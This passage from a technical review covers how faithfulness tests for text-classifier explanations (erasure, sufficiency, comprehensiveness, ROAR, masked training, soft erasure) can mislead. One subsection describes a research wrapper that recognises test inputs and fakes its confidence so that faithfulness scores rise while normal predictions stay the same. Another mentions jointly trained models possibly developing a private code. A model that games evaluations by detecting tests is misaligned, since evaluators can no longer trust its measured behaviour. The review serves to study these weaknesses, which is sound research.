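Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, reached a more favourable view of sparse attention with a different test. A classifier makes a decision, an explainer sends a few words from the text without their order, and a "layperson", usually a simple linear model, has to guess the decision from those words. The score is the percentage of texts on which the guess matches the classifier's decision, whether or not that decision is correct.

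The classifiers were BiLSTMs with softmax or sparse attention. In the table, the explainer sends a fixed number of words in every column except the last, where it sends every word with a non-zero sparsemax weight. AG News contains news articles labeled by topic, Yelp contains reviews with five possible ratings, and SNLI contains pairs of sentences. In SNLI, the layperson always sees the second sentence in full, so even randomly chosen words score well.

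| Dataset | Fixed number of words | Random | Gradients | Softmax attention | Sparsemax attention | All non-zero words (average number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 5 | 69.4 | 79.4 | 84.2 | 85.2 | 85.2 (2.6) |
| IMDb | 10 | 67.3 | 86.3 | 93.1 | 93.3 | 93.2 (12.9) |
| AG News | 10 | 92.4 | 96.5 | 97.6 | 95.9 | 95.9 (4.1) |
| Yelp | 10 | 58.3 | 70.5 | 81.0 | 82.5 | 83.6 (23.9) |
| SNLI | 4 | 75.8 | 76.7 | 78.7 | 82.9 | 82.0 (8.3) |

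Sparsemax beat softmax on four of the five datasets, but Treviso and Martins warn that scores are comparable only between explainers of the same classifier. The two kinds of attention belong to different classifiers, one of which may be easier to imitate. The last two columns, however, share a classifier, and they show that sparsemax can itself determine the length of the message with little or no loss.

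On IMDb and SNLI, success rose as the message grew to a few words, then fell as it got longer. A layperson that receives the whole text is simply another classifier, and the message contains no information about the original classifier. Treviso and Martins take this as a reason to prefer short explanations.

The benefit of sparse attention was less clear with human laypeople, who saw the words as a shuffled cloud. On 200 IMDb reviews, their answers matched the classifier's 89.25% of the time with the top five softmax words and 89% with the top five sparsemax words. When they saw all the words with non-zero attention, 12.8 on average, their answers matched 87.75% of the time.

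Treviso and Martins also trained an explainer and a machine layperson together, which could let the two develop a private code. To discourage this, they banned common function words such as "the" and usually hid the classifier's decision from the explainer during training. Given an average of 2.7 words per IMDb review, the machine layperson matched the classifier's decision on 98.5% of reviews, and people matched it on 96.75%. On SNLI, the machine reached 93.5% but people only 58%. A private code could explain this gap, but so could real clues that people can't recognise out of context.

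Meister and colleagues compare attention with each word's influence on the classifier, while Treviso and Martins test whether the selected words convey the classifier's decision, so both results can hold for the same review. If attention falls on the hidden state at "waste", the word "waste" tells a layperson that the verdict is negative, even if most of that state's content came from the rest of the sentence. Treviso and Martins treat successful communication as a sign of plausibility.

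They also describe sparse attention as more faithful "by construction", because a state with zero weight drops out of the average. This guarantee doesn't extend to words, because in a BiLSTM with sparse attention, a word whose own state has zero weight can still affect the prediction through its neighbours' states. In Lei and colleagues' design, the predictor never reads a dropped word.

### Larger Transformers

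In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that earlier formal arguments against attention as explanation are wrong. They isolate the part of the attention weights that affects the output, which they call efficient attention. They report that it gives minimal necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting the output on tasks that require context. This supports a role for attention in explaining Transformers, but it concerns efficient attention rather than sparsity.

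*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a much larger experiment with sparsity, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Additional training cut the attention connections to about 0.4% of the original number without worsening the models' performance on the pretraining task. The circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections between their components. A Transformer uses attention to mix information from different words, so removing most connections could make it easier to trace a mixed state back to its sources. That would address the weakness in the earlier classifiers, but simpler circuits don't establish whether a short highlight contains the right words.

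Removing whole attention layers is a cruder way to reduce attention. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* tested the removal of up to 16 layers on eight datasets and five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Explanations from LIME and from an approximation of Shapley values often scored worse on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, sometimes even when the model's accuracy was stable.

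## How models behave on fragments of text, and what this does to the tests

A classifier with sparse attention still processes every word, but a sufficiency test of a three-word highlight gives the model only those three words. Most models are never trained on such fragments, and their output on them can be strange.

### Questions cut down to a word or two

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a procedure called input reduction to shorten a text without changing the model's answer. It scores each word by how much the model's confidence falls without it, removes the lowest-scoring word, and repeats this on the remaining words until the next removal would change the answer. To find even shorter fragments, they tried removing any of up to five low-scoring words at each step.

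Feng and colleagues used three tasks. In SQuAD, the model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. In SNLI, it judges whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. They shortened only the question or the second sentence and left the paragraph, first sentence or image whole.

One SQuAD paragraph describes how John Jacob Astor IV invested $100,000 in a new lighting system by Nikola Tesla, who spent the money on his Colorado Springs experiments instead. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model gave the right answer with a confidence of 0.78. When the procedure reduced the question to "did", the model gave the same answer and its confidence rose to 0.91. As a highlight of the question, "did" has a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the whole question's score of 0.

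Fragments averaged 2.27 words in SQuAD, 1.50 in SNLI and 2.30 in VQA. The model's confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis and quiz questions, where the model has no second text or image to rely on.

People did much worse. For each task, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly and showed the originals to one group of crowd workers and the fragments to another. They also asked workers to choose between each fragment and an equally short one made by deleting words at random.

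| Task | Accuracy on originals (%) | Accuracy on fragments (%) | Preferred the fragment to random words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7 |
| SNLI, second sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| SNLI, second sentence contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6 |

The model was right on all these fragments because the procedure never lets its answer change. People's accuracy hardly fell on the "neither" pairs, probably because "neither" is a sensible guess when only a word or two of the second sentence is left.

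Questions can stop making sense very early. Another paragraph says that the Broncos practised at Stanford University before the Super Bowl, while the Panthers used the San Jose State facility. The procedure first removes "Broncos" from "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" No reader could then tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence stays at about 0.9 down to "Where did practice Super?" It drops to 0.5 or below only when "Where" is also removed.

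The importance scores can also change abruptly. In a third question, removing one other word moved "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. This is a problem for the top-k rule, because it chooses words by their scores in the full text, and a sufficiency test then presents those words alone.

The problem persisted in newer models. *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (Longpre, Lu and DuBois, 2020) repeated the experiment on six datasets with BERT and XLNet, two extensively pretrained Transformers. Across the datasets, questions averaged between 8 and 19 tokens, and fragments between 1 and 3. On SQuAD, BERT was more confident with the fragment than with the full question in 85% of cases. In 40% of cases the fragment was empty, so the model gave the same answer with no question.

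These results weaken one argument for short highlights, which is that a two-word highlight is less likely than a long one to pass a sufficiency test, so a pass is stronger evidence. If a search can usually find one or two words that pass, a pass is weak evidence for a highlight that the search chose because it passed.

### Two readings of a fragment

Perhaps the model can answer without most of the question, and the fragment shows what it relies on. Carter and colleagues interpret their sufficient input subsets this way. These are minimal sets of words, like the three in the beer review, that are enough to keep the model's output above a chosen threshold. The search for them resembles input reduction. Carter and colleagues warn that a model may behave counterintuitively, so an explanation that seems unreasonable may be accurate.

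Their best evidence comes from 422 networks that predict whether a particular protein will bind to a stretch of DNA. Biologists already know the DNA patterns that these proteins bind to, and the sufficient subsets matched those patterns more closely than highlights from other methods did. A network could hardly predict binding well without using such patterns, so the subsets probably contained what the networks relied on.

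Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found a result for small photographs similar to the one for SQuAD fragments. They kept the 5% of pixels that best supported a network's prediction and blanked the rest. People could make out nothing meaningful in what was left, but the networks classified these remnants as accurately as the full images, and slightly more confidently. New networks trained only on the remnants were nearly as accurate on unseen images as networks trained on whole ones. Carter and colleagues take this as proof that the pixels contain real statistical patterns, and point out that Feng and colleagues had not tested this for text.

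The proof has a gap. The original network chose the pixels to support its own prediction, which was usually right, so the new networks may have learned the category partly from the positions of the pixels that were kept, which is a form of label encoding.

Alternatively, the fragment is an out-of-distribution input, and the model's response to it is weak evidence about the original prediction. The model learned from whole questions, and nothing in its training determined how it should respond to "did". Feng and colleagues favour this explanation. Neural networks are often overconfident, and some image classifiers confidently assign a category to pure noise. Standard training rewards confidence in the right answer but does not reward uncertainty about meaningless inputs. Overfitting late in training does not fully explain the behaviour, since earlier training checkpoints of the SQuAD model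 gave similar results.

Longpre and colleagues found some evidence that overconfidence is not the whole explanation. Pretrained models usually have more realistic confidence, but their fragments were no easier for people to understand. Fragments were also fairly stable, with an average overlap of 57% between training runs that differed only in random seed, compared with 14% for random words. Fragments that a model produced for one dataset also helped models trained on other datasets, closing an average of 46.6% of the gap in performance between random words and full questions. This suggests that the fragments retain some useful information.

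The photographs gave a very different result. A network classified 94.8% of its own remnants correctly, but a second network of the same design classified only 25.8% of them correctly. Carter, Jain and colleagues infer that there are many different patterns a network can learn to use. The low figure also fits the out-of-distribution explanation, because two networks may well respond differently to inputs that neither has seen.

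The two readings are partly compatible. "Did" is enough for the model to give its answer, but this doesn't show how the model used the full question. In the Super Bowl example, the fragment suggests that the team's name is irrelevant. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" in the full question would test this. If the answer changed to San Jose State, the model was using the name, and "Stanford University" was only its default when no name was present. Removing words cannot distinguish such a model from one that ignores names.

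Feng and colleagues' own remedy was further training that keeps the model accurate on normal inputs and makes it as uncertain as possible on fragments. It maximises

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃)),

where x is a normal input with the correct answer y, x̃ is a fragment from input reduction, H is entropy and λ sets the balance. For the Tesla question, the fragment grew from "did" to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. The average SQuAD fragment grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, and people's F1 on the fragments rose from 31.7 to 51.6. The model's accuracy on full questions hardly changed (77.4% before, 78.0% after).

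The shortest sufficient fragment more than doubled in length after training that targeted the model's response to fragments. The new model may also process full questions differently, but the extra length doesn't prove that it does. A short measured highlight can therefore reflect how a model handles missing words, as well as how few words it uses when it sees the full question.

The remedy may also hurt performance. When Longpre and colleagues trained BERT in a similar way, its F1 on other question-answering datasets fell by an average of 2.7 points, although the effect varied a lot between datasets. They conclude that researchers should not assume the fragments are a fault to be corrected.

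### Retraining on reduced inputs

If models respond oddly to reduced inputs because they have never seen any, one solution is to train a new model on such inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) developed this method for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* and call it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". An attribution method ranks the pixels in every training and test image. The tester replaces the top-ranked share with the average colour, then trains a new network on the altered training images. The further its accuracy falls on the altered test images, the better the ranking was at finding informative pixels.

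Removing 90% of the pixels at random from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, cut the accuracy of a network trained on the intact images from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained on images with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.53%. Most of the first network's drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from the loss of information.

Retraining also changed which methods appeared to work. Gradients and two related methods appeared to find important pixels when the model was not retrained, but after retraining they were no better than random rankings and often worse. Two methods that combine many noisy versions of the same scores did far better than random.

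The main objection to retraining is that the retrained model is not the one being explained. Suppose a review contains "great" and "superb", and the original model uses only "great", so highlighting "great" is correct. A model retrained on reviews without "great" can learn to use "superb" instead, so its accuracy may not fall, and the correct highlight gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues accept this limitation. They argue that a fall in accuracy is good evidence for a ranking, but that the absence of a fall may mean either that the ranking is bad or that the removed information was redundant. They suggest removing increasing shares of the input and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once all the redundant copies are gone.

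ROAR also cannot test a single highlight, because it evaluates a method over a whole dataset. It takes a lot of computation, too. Hooker and colleagues had to create 540 altered image datasets and train five networks on each. Researchers who later applied ROAR to text point out that it leaks the correct label, since the new model can learn to predict it from which words are missing. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent blurriness bias in ROAR's scores.

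### Training with masked text

A second repair keeps a single model but trains it on incomplete texts from the start. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) first dispute the usual view, argued by Hooker and colleagues, that without retraining nobody can tell whether accuracy fell because information was lost or because the input was unfamiliar. They reply that when one particular trained model's confidence drops, it clearly drops because the tester replaced some words.

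Hase and colleagues' own objection is that the size of the drop can depend largely on the model's random starting weights and training settings. For example, BERT might learn to classify the sentiment of single words, and a tester might then measure a word's importance by replacing it with the mask token. The measurement depends on the model's output for the mask token alone, which never appeared in the training data, so the starting weights and training settings largely determine that output. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, so Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term they borrow from Jacovi and Goldberg.

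Their remedy adds a second copy of every training text, which keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and the same label. This lowered accuracy on normal texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with randomly removed words by up to 22.9 points.

The new training also made the method of removing words matter much less. In ordinary models, replacing words with a string of zeros could lower accuracy by up to 10 points more than replacing them with mask tokens. With the new training, these differences almost disappeared. Kamp and colleagues found that deleting and masking the words around human highlights gave similar sufficiency scores even without such training. This agreement doesn't solve the underlying problem, since both kinds of text may be equally unfamiliar to a model.

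The table shows how sufficiency and comprehensiveness changed for highlights from LIME. Each score is an average over several highlight lengths.

| Dataset | Sufficiency: ordinary training | Sufficiency: masked training | Comprehensiveness: ordinary training | Comprehensiveness: masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| BoolQ | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Evidence Inference | −0.16 | −0.15 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
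| FEVER | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| MultiRC | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Comprehensiveness fell in all five datasets, while sufficiency clearly changed only on SNLI. Hase and colleagues explain this by saying that an ordinary model's confidence is easier to push to 0 or 1, because its training doesn't govern its output on incomplete texts. But the scores in each pair belong to different models, and a model that has learned to handle missing words should lose less confidence when words are removed, so the lower scores don't mean that LIME became less faithful. A training choice that hardly affects accuracy on normal texts can change comprehensiveness by 0.16.

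The same experiments show how much a search can improve a score. Hase and colleagues allowed each method up to about 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. Random search, a simple method that tries random highlights and keeps the one with the best score, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. On SNLI with ordinary training, its average sufficiency was −0.02, slightly better than the full text. With masked training it was 0.15, so highlights with good scores were harder to find by chance.

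Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended masked training to any amount of missing text. In each training batch, they left half the texts whole and masked a random share of tokens, from 0% to 100%, in the other half. Using RoBERTa on 16 datasets, they found no general loss of accuracy on whole texts. However, training took up to about twice as long and sometimes failed on two artificial reading tasks.

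In their simplest check, Madsen and colleagues mask every token, leaving only the length of the text as information. A model should then do at least as well as one that always gives the most common answer. RoBERTa did worse than that with ordinary training, but not with masked training. They also compared the model's internal states on masked texts with its states on validation texts, which is a useful safeguard because explanations don't remove words at random. With masked training, this comparison rarely flagged the masked texts as unusual. They acknowledge that such a statistical test can detect out-of-distribution inputs but can never prove that there are none.

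One way to score an attribution method is to mask the top-scoring tokens (say, 10%), recalculate the scores on what remains, and repeat until no text is left. Recalculating deals with redundancy, because once "great" is gone, "superb" can move to the top. The score compares the model's performance at each stage with its performance after random masking. A score of 0% means the method is no better than random, and 100% means performance immediately falls to what it is when all the text is masked.

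The next table compares this test with a version of ROAR that also recalculates the scores. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and bAbI-2 contains short artificial stories with questions. The integrated gradients method adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

| Attribution method | SST-2: ROAR | SST-2: masked training | bAbI-2: ROAR | bAbI-2: masked training |
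|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 26.1% | 40.4% | 57.8% | 96.3% |
| Gradients × input | 18.6% | 23.5% | 48.1% | 92.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 32.9% | 45.3% | 42.0% | 98.3% |

All six scores rose, and the score for integrated gradients on bAbI-2 more than doubled. The comparison can't establish Madsen and colleagues' claim that masked training makes explanations more faithful, because the models being explained are different and ROAR's scores have the problems already described. Madsen and colleagues consider the test invalid without masked training, so by their own standard it can't be used for a direct comparison with an ordinary model.

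Methods that distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it can score above 100%, because removing only the favourable words can push the model towards the wrong answer. The best score on SST-2 was 187%, from a search designed to find the order of removal that scores highest on the test itself.

Masked training avoids ROAR's main fault, since the tested model can be the one that people use. However, it can't help explain an existing model that was trained in the ordinary way. It also requires deciding how a model ought to respond to a fragment. Feng and colleagues trained models to be as uncertain as possible on their fragments, while Hase and colleagues trained models to predict the original label on theirs. "Did" should get a worse sufficiency score with a model trained the first way than with one trained the second way, even if both models handle full questions identically.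 Hsia and colleagues object more broadly that making the inputs familiar removes an obvious flaw in the tests but gives no positive reason to believe that the tests measure faithfulness.

The method no longer depends on small classifiers. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that learns from masked text throughout pretraining. The model therefore has a trained representation of a position with no information, which a tester can use to remove a word. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Steerling-8B also has other features meant to make it interpretable, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of masking alone.

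### Raising the scores without changing the highlights

Hsia and colleagues, who also defeated the EVAL-X test for label encoding, showed how easily someone can exploit a model's unconstrained behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They built a wrapper, a program that receives each text before the original model does. It contains a BERT-based detector trained to recognise whole texts, highlights on their own and texts with the highlight removed. For the last two, the detector also predicts which label the highlight was meant to explain.

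If the detector recognises a whole text, the wrapper returns the original model's output. If the detector recognises a highlight for "positive", the wrapper reports a confidence of 1 in "positive". If the detector recognises a text without that highlight, the wrapper reports a confidence of 0. Predictions and highlights on whole texts therefore stay the same, but the confidence that the erasure tests measure is artificial.

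Hsia and colleagues highlighted the top 10% of tokens. The table reverses the signs of their sufficiency scores so that lower is better.

| Dataset | Highlights | Comprehensiveness: original | Comprehensiveness: with wrapper | Sufficiency: original | Sufficiency: with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Movie Reviews | Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
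| Movie Reviews | LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| BoolQ | Attention | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| BoolQ | Integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| BoolQ | LIME | 0.09 | 0.73 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

The F1 score for predictions did not change, at 92.4 on Movie Reviews and 58.4 on BoolQ. If a model's confidence on the full text is c, the best possible comprehensiveness is c and the best possible sufficiency is c − 1, so comprehensiveness minus sufficiency can never exceed 1. For integrated gradients on BoolQ, the wrapper scored 0.73 on comprehensiveness and −0.25 on sufficiency, a difference of 0.98. Its scores were further from the limit on Movie Reviews, where the detector made more mistakes.

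The biggest gains were in comprehensiveness, even though that test leaves 90% of the text in place. A text with a few words missing looks much more natural than a highlight on its own, but a detector can still recognise it. Short highlights therefore do not protect against this kind of manipulation.

The experiment shows that a high score does not establish faithfulness. The system classifies normal film reviews in the same way with and without the wrapper, and its attention highlights are the same. The highlights therefore explain those classifications equally well in both cases, but their comprehensiveness is 0.89 with the wrapper and 0.18 without it. The higher score correctly measures how much confidence the wrapped system loses when the highlighted words are removed. However, the system loses confidence because the detector flags the input as a test, which never happens with a normal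 review.

Scores from an unmanipulated model can still be informative. Hsia and colleagues trained their detector specifically to recognise highlights and texts with the highlights removed, which ordinary training does not aim to do. In Chan and colleagues' experiments with ordinary models, real explanations scored better than random ones on comprehensiveness about three-quarters of the time, which would be unlikely if the scores were only artefacts. The effect of masked training on LIME's scores suggests that ordinary models also have some unintended distortion. Masked training would not stop a deliberate wrapper, because the wrapper can intercept a fragment before the model receives it. A good score is therefore stronger evidence when the tester knows how the model was built, and weaker when it comes from a developer who stands to gain from it.

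## Metrics that favour dense attributions

Erasure scores can mislead even when nobody manipulates them, because they depend on how much text the tester keeps or removes. Keeping any half of a review will usually preserve the prediction, and removing any half will usually disturb it. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) treats both tendencies as natural properties of the tests.

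In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras plotted the two scores at individual highlight lengths on four datasets. Both scores generally improved with length, for random highlights as well as real ones. But longer highlights generally made it harder to tell real explanations from random ones, because a long random highlight also contains enough evidence. On MultiRC, 30% highlights scored better than 20% highlights, but real explanations were distinguished from random ones less often, so choosing the length with the best score would give a less informative test.

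### Fixed and variable lengths

Comparing methods at the same highlight length, or the same set of lengths, takes some care when their explanations use different units. The top three phrase pairs contain more words than the top three single words, so Sun raises k for the single words until both highlights cover the same number of tokens.

A fixed highlight length makes methods comparable but may suit few individual texts. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, instead choose a length for each text. They start from one method's attribution scores and mask the top word, then the top two, and so on up to a maximum length. At each step they measure how much the model's output differs from its output on the full text. The highlight is the set of words whose masking changes the output most. To save time on long texts, they increase the number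 of masked words in steps of 2% of the text's length.

With a ceiling of 20%, the average highlight covered about 16% of the text for film-review sentences and news topics and 15% for MultiRC. With a ceiling of 10%, it covered about 7% for clinical trial abstracts. The average highlight was about one word below the ceiling on a short sentence and about 15 words below it on MultiRC.

The shorter highlights were more comprehensive than those at the ceiling in 25 of 48 comparisons, equal in 13 and less comprehensive in 10, all on the two datasets with short texts. Sufficiency usually got slightly worse. Part of the gain in comprehensiveness comes from the search itself, which looks for the words whose removal changes the output most.

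These lengths depend heavily on the ceiling the researcher sets, so they are not a reliable measure of sparsity. When Chrysostomou and Aletras doubled the ceiling, the average highlight also roughly doubled, to 30% for film-review sentences, 33% for news topics, 29% for MultiRC and 15% for the clinical trials. Removing more words tends to change the output more, so the search often stops near the ceiling. Variable lengths can still help with individual texts. For "It's just incredibly dull", the fixed 20% highlight was "incredibly", while a search with a 40% ceiling, which could also choose the attribution method, found "incredibly dull".

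### Soft erasure

Zhao and Aletras propose not using a highlight length. They also object that ordinary erasure ignores the scores within a highlight. If two methods both rank "like" and "movie" highest but weight them differently, their highlights get identical results.

Their soft tests blur each word in proportion to its score. A language model represents a token as a vector, a list of numbers. For a token with vector xᵢ and a score aᵢ between 0 and 1, the tester computes

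xᵢ′ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ,

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and each entry of eᵢ is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. For sufficiency q is aᵢ, and for comprehensiveness it is 1 − aᵢ. If "nice" has a score of 0.7 and a vector of 768 numbers, the sufficiency test keeps about 538 of them and the comprehensiveness test about 230.

Let N be the null difference, the fall in confidence when the tester sets every vector to zero. Let D₁ be the fall when important words keep most of their numbers, and D₂ the fall when they lose most of them, with negative values counted as zero. The formulas then simplify to

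soft sufficiency = 1 − D₁/N

soft comprehensiveness = D₂/N.

Higher is better for both scores, unlike the ERASER sufficiency score, for which lower is better. If N is 0.8, D₁ is 0.2 and D₂ is 0.6, both scores are 0.75.

Partial masking is meant to produce more natural inputs than deleting whole words. In Zhao and Aletras's experiments, soft comprehensiveness ranked a real explanation above a random one in 52.9% of pairs, and soft sufficiency did so in 46.2%. These rates are still weak, though they are 13.5 and 11.3 percentage points higher than those of the ordinary versions.

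Both soft tests give full marks to an explanation that assigns every word a score of 1, even though it doesn't distinguish any word from any other. The sufficiency test keeps the whole text, so D₁ is 0 and the test score is 1. The comprehensiveness test blanks the whole text, so D₂ equals N and the test score is again 1.

One of Zhao and Aletras's examples may show this effect. For a news report about the American softball team, integrated gradients gave the words nearly equal scores. The ordinary tests hardly distinguished this explanation from a random one, but it scored 0.997 on soft comprehensiveness and 0.962 on soft sufficiency. Zhao and Aletras count this as a success for the soft tests, which take all the words into account. But nearly equal word scores would produce the same result if they were all close to 1, whichever words the model had used.

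### From labels to generated text

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted the soft tests to models that generate text. Such a model spreads its probability over a whole vocabulary, and Zhao and Shan found that the probability of one particular token often collapsed almost to zero after any masking. They therefore compare the full distributions with the Hellinger distance,

H(P, P′) = (1/√2) × √[Σ (√pᵢ − √pᵢ′)²],

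which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If H₀ is the distance between the outputs for the original and the blanked input, and H₁ and H₂ are the distances for the two kinds of soft masking, then

soft sufficiency = max(0, H₀ − H₁)/H₀

soft comprehensiveness = H₂/H₀.

Zhao and Shan used these scores to test ReAGent, their own attribution method, which replaces words in the prompt with plausible substitutes and tracks the probability of the next token. They compared it with seven other methods on six models and three tasks, and reported each result as the logarithm of the ratio of the method's score to the score of random attributions. A value below zero is worse than random. ReAGent had the best average in 17 of 18 comparisons. But for soft sufficiency, 13 of the 24 averages by method and task were below zero, compared with one for soft comprehensiveness.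 Zhao and Shan interpret negative values as unfaithfulness, but a sparse method could also fall below zero because random scores kept more of the text.

Other researchers have also used the soft tests. *Noiser* (2025) uses them to compare attribution methods for large language models, and *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) reports their results alongside the ordinary scores.

### Eighty words against eighteen

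*Grad-ELLM* (Huang and Chan, 2026) checks how much text each method keeps. Its version of the test keeps or blanks a word's whole vector, so the expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores. A method that gives every word a middling score therefore keeps much more text than one that concentrates its scores on a few words.

The table shows Huang and Chan's results for Llama on IMDb film reviews. "Gradients" is the plain gradient method. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference input, and value zeroing blanks one token at a time and records the effect inside the model. Grad-ELLM, their own method, combines gradients with attention and is designed to spread its scores widely. The last column gives the results after the correction described below. Higher is better in both score columns, but scores can't be compared between the two columns.

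| Method | Expected words kept | Soft sufficiency, original | Soft sufficiency, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Gradients × input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Gradients | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |

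In the original scores, random attributions beat every established method, including integrated gradients (0.132 to 0.089). They kept more than four times as many words as integrated gradients. Value zeroing, the sparsest method, came last. After the correction, value zeroing ranked second and random attributions ranked last.

Huang and Chan conclude that higher scores on both original tests reflect the number of words involved. Their figures support this much better for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness. In the comprehensiveness test, removing about 80 words using random scores gave a result of only 0.005, while removing about 20 using DeepLIFT gave 0.006.

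### Equalising the words kept

To make the comparison fair, Huang and Chan choose a target share π and raise every score to a power α, which they set separately for each method and text so that

(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π,

where m is the number of words and s₁ to sₘ are the scores. A power below 1 raises the scores, because they lie between 0 and 1, and a power above 1 lowers them.

Take an invented text of four words and a target of 0.375, or 1.5 words.

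| Attribution | Original scores | Words kept | Power | New scores | Words kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.81, 0.09, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.95 | ½ | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Dense | 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.64, 0.36, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.5 |

The order of the words stays the same, and the sparse attribution is still more selective. It keeps its top word 90% of the time, compared with 64% for the dense one. Each method now gains only if the words it favours are the ones that preserve the output.

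The correction suits small but positive scores better than sparse highlights that score many words at exactly zero, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. A method that gives 90% of the words a score of zero can never keep more than 10% of them.

Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 targets from 5% to 95%, average 15 random maskings at each, and report the area under the resulting curve. They use two classification tasks on film reviews, the yes/no questions of BoolQ, and two text-generation tasks. These are the averages over the five datasets for Llama 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 70B.

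| Method | Sufficiency: Llama 8B | Sufficiency: Mistral | Sufficiency: Llama 70B | Comprehensiveness: Llama 8B | Comprehensiveness: Mistral | Comprehensiveness: Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.619 | 0.768 | 0.507 | 0.416 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.590 | 0.887 | 0.517 | 0.370 |
| Gradients × input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.595 | 0.878 | 0.493 | 0.372 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.601 | 0.864 | 0.499 | 0.366 |
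| Gradients | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.603 | 0.878 | 0.490 | 0.385 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.593 | 0.766 | 0.516 | 0.378 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.419 | – | 0.761 | 0.502 | – |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.919 | 0.520 | 0.420 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.510 | 0.779 | 0.499 | 0.377 |

On sufficiency, random scores ranked last for all three models, as they should. ReAGent, which had ranked first in nearly every comparison in the paper that introduced it, ranked second to last for both models on which Huang and Chan tested it. The models differ from those in the earlier study, so the correction may not be the only reason for its lower rank.

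Comprehensiveness is less reassuring, because random scores sometimes beat real attribution methods on it. On the smaller Llama, they beat attention, value zeroing and ReAGent. They also beat both simpler gradient methods on Mistral and three methods on the larger Llama. On single film-review sentences with Mistral, they beat all eight real methods.

Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness for each model, but this lead is fragile. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan chose the number of network layers that gave Grad-ELLM its best results. On the smaller Llama, the lead also depends on BoolQ, where scores ran from 1.56 to 2.40. A score above 1 means masking part of the input changed the output more than blanking all of it. Without BoolQ, value zeroing would lead with an average of 0.568, Grad-ELLM would be fourth with 0.550, and random scores would beat only ReAGent.

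Part of the problem may be that masking some words also redirects the model's attention among the others. In a variant of the test, Huang and Chan reused the attention weights from the full text, so that masking changed only the content each word contributed. On comprehensiveness, random scores then beat only ReAGent with the smaller Llama and only integrated gradients, by 0.001, with Mistral. Grad-ELLM fell behind six other methods on the smaller Llama.

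### How few words the methods can handle

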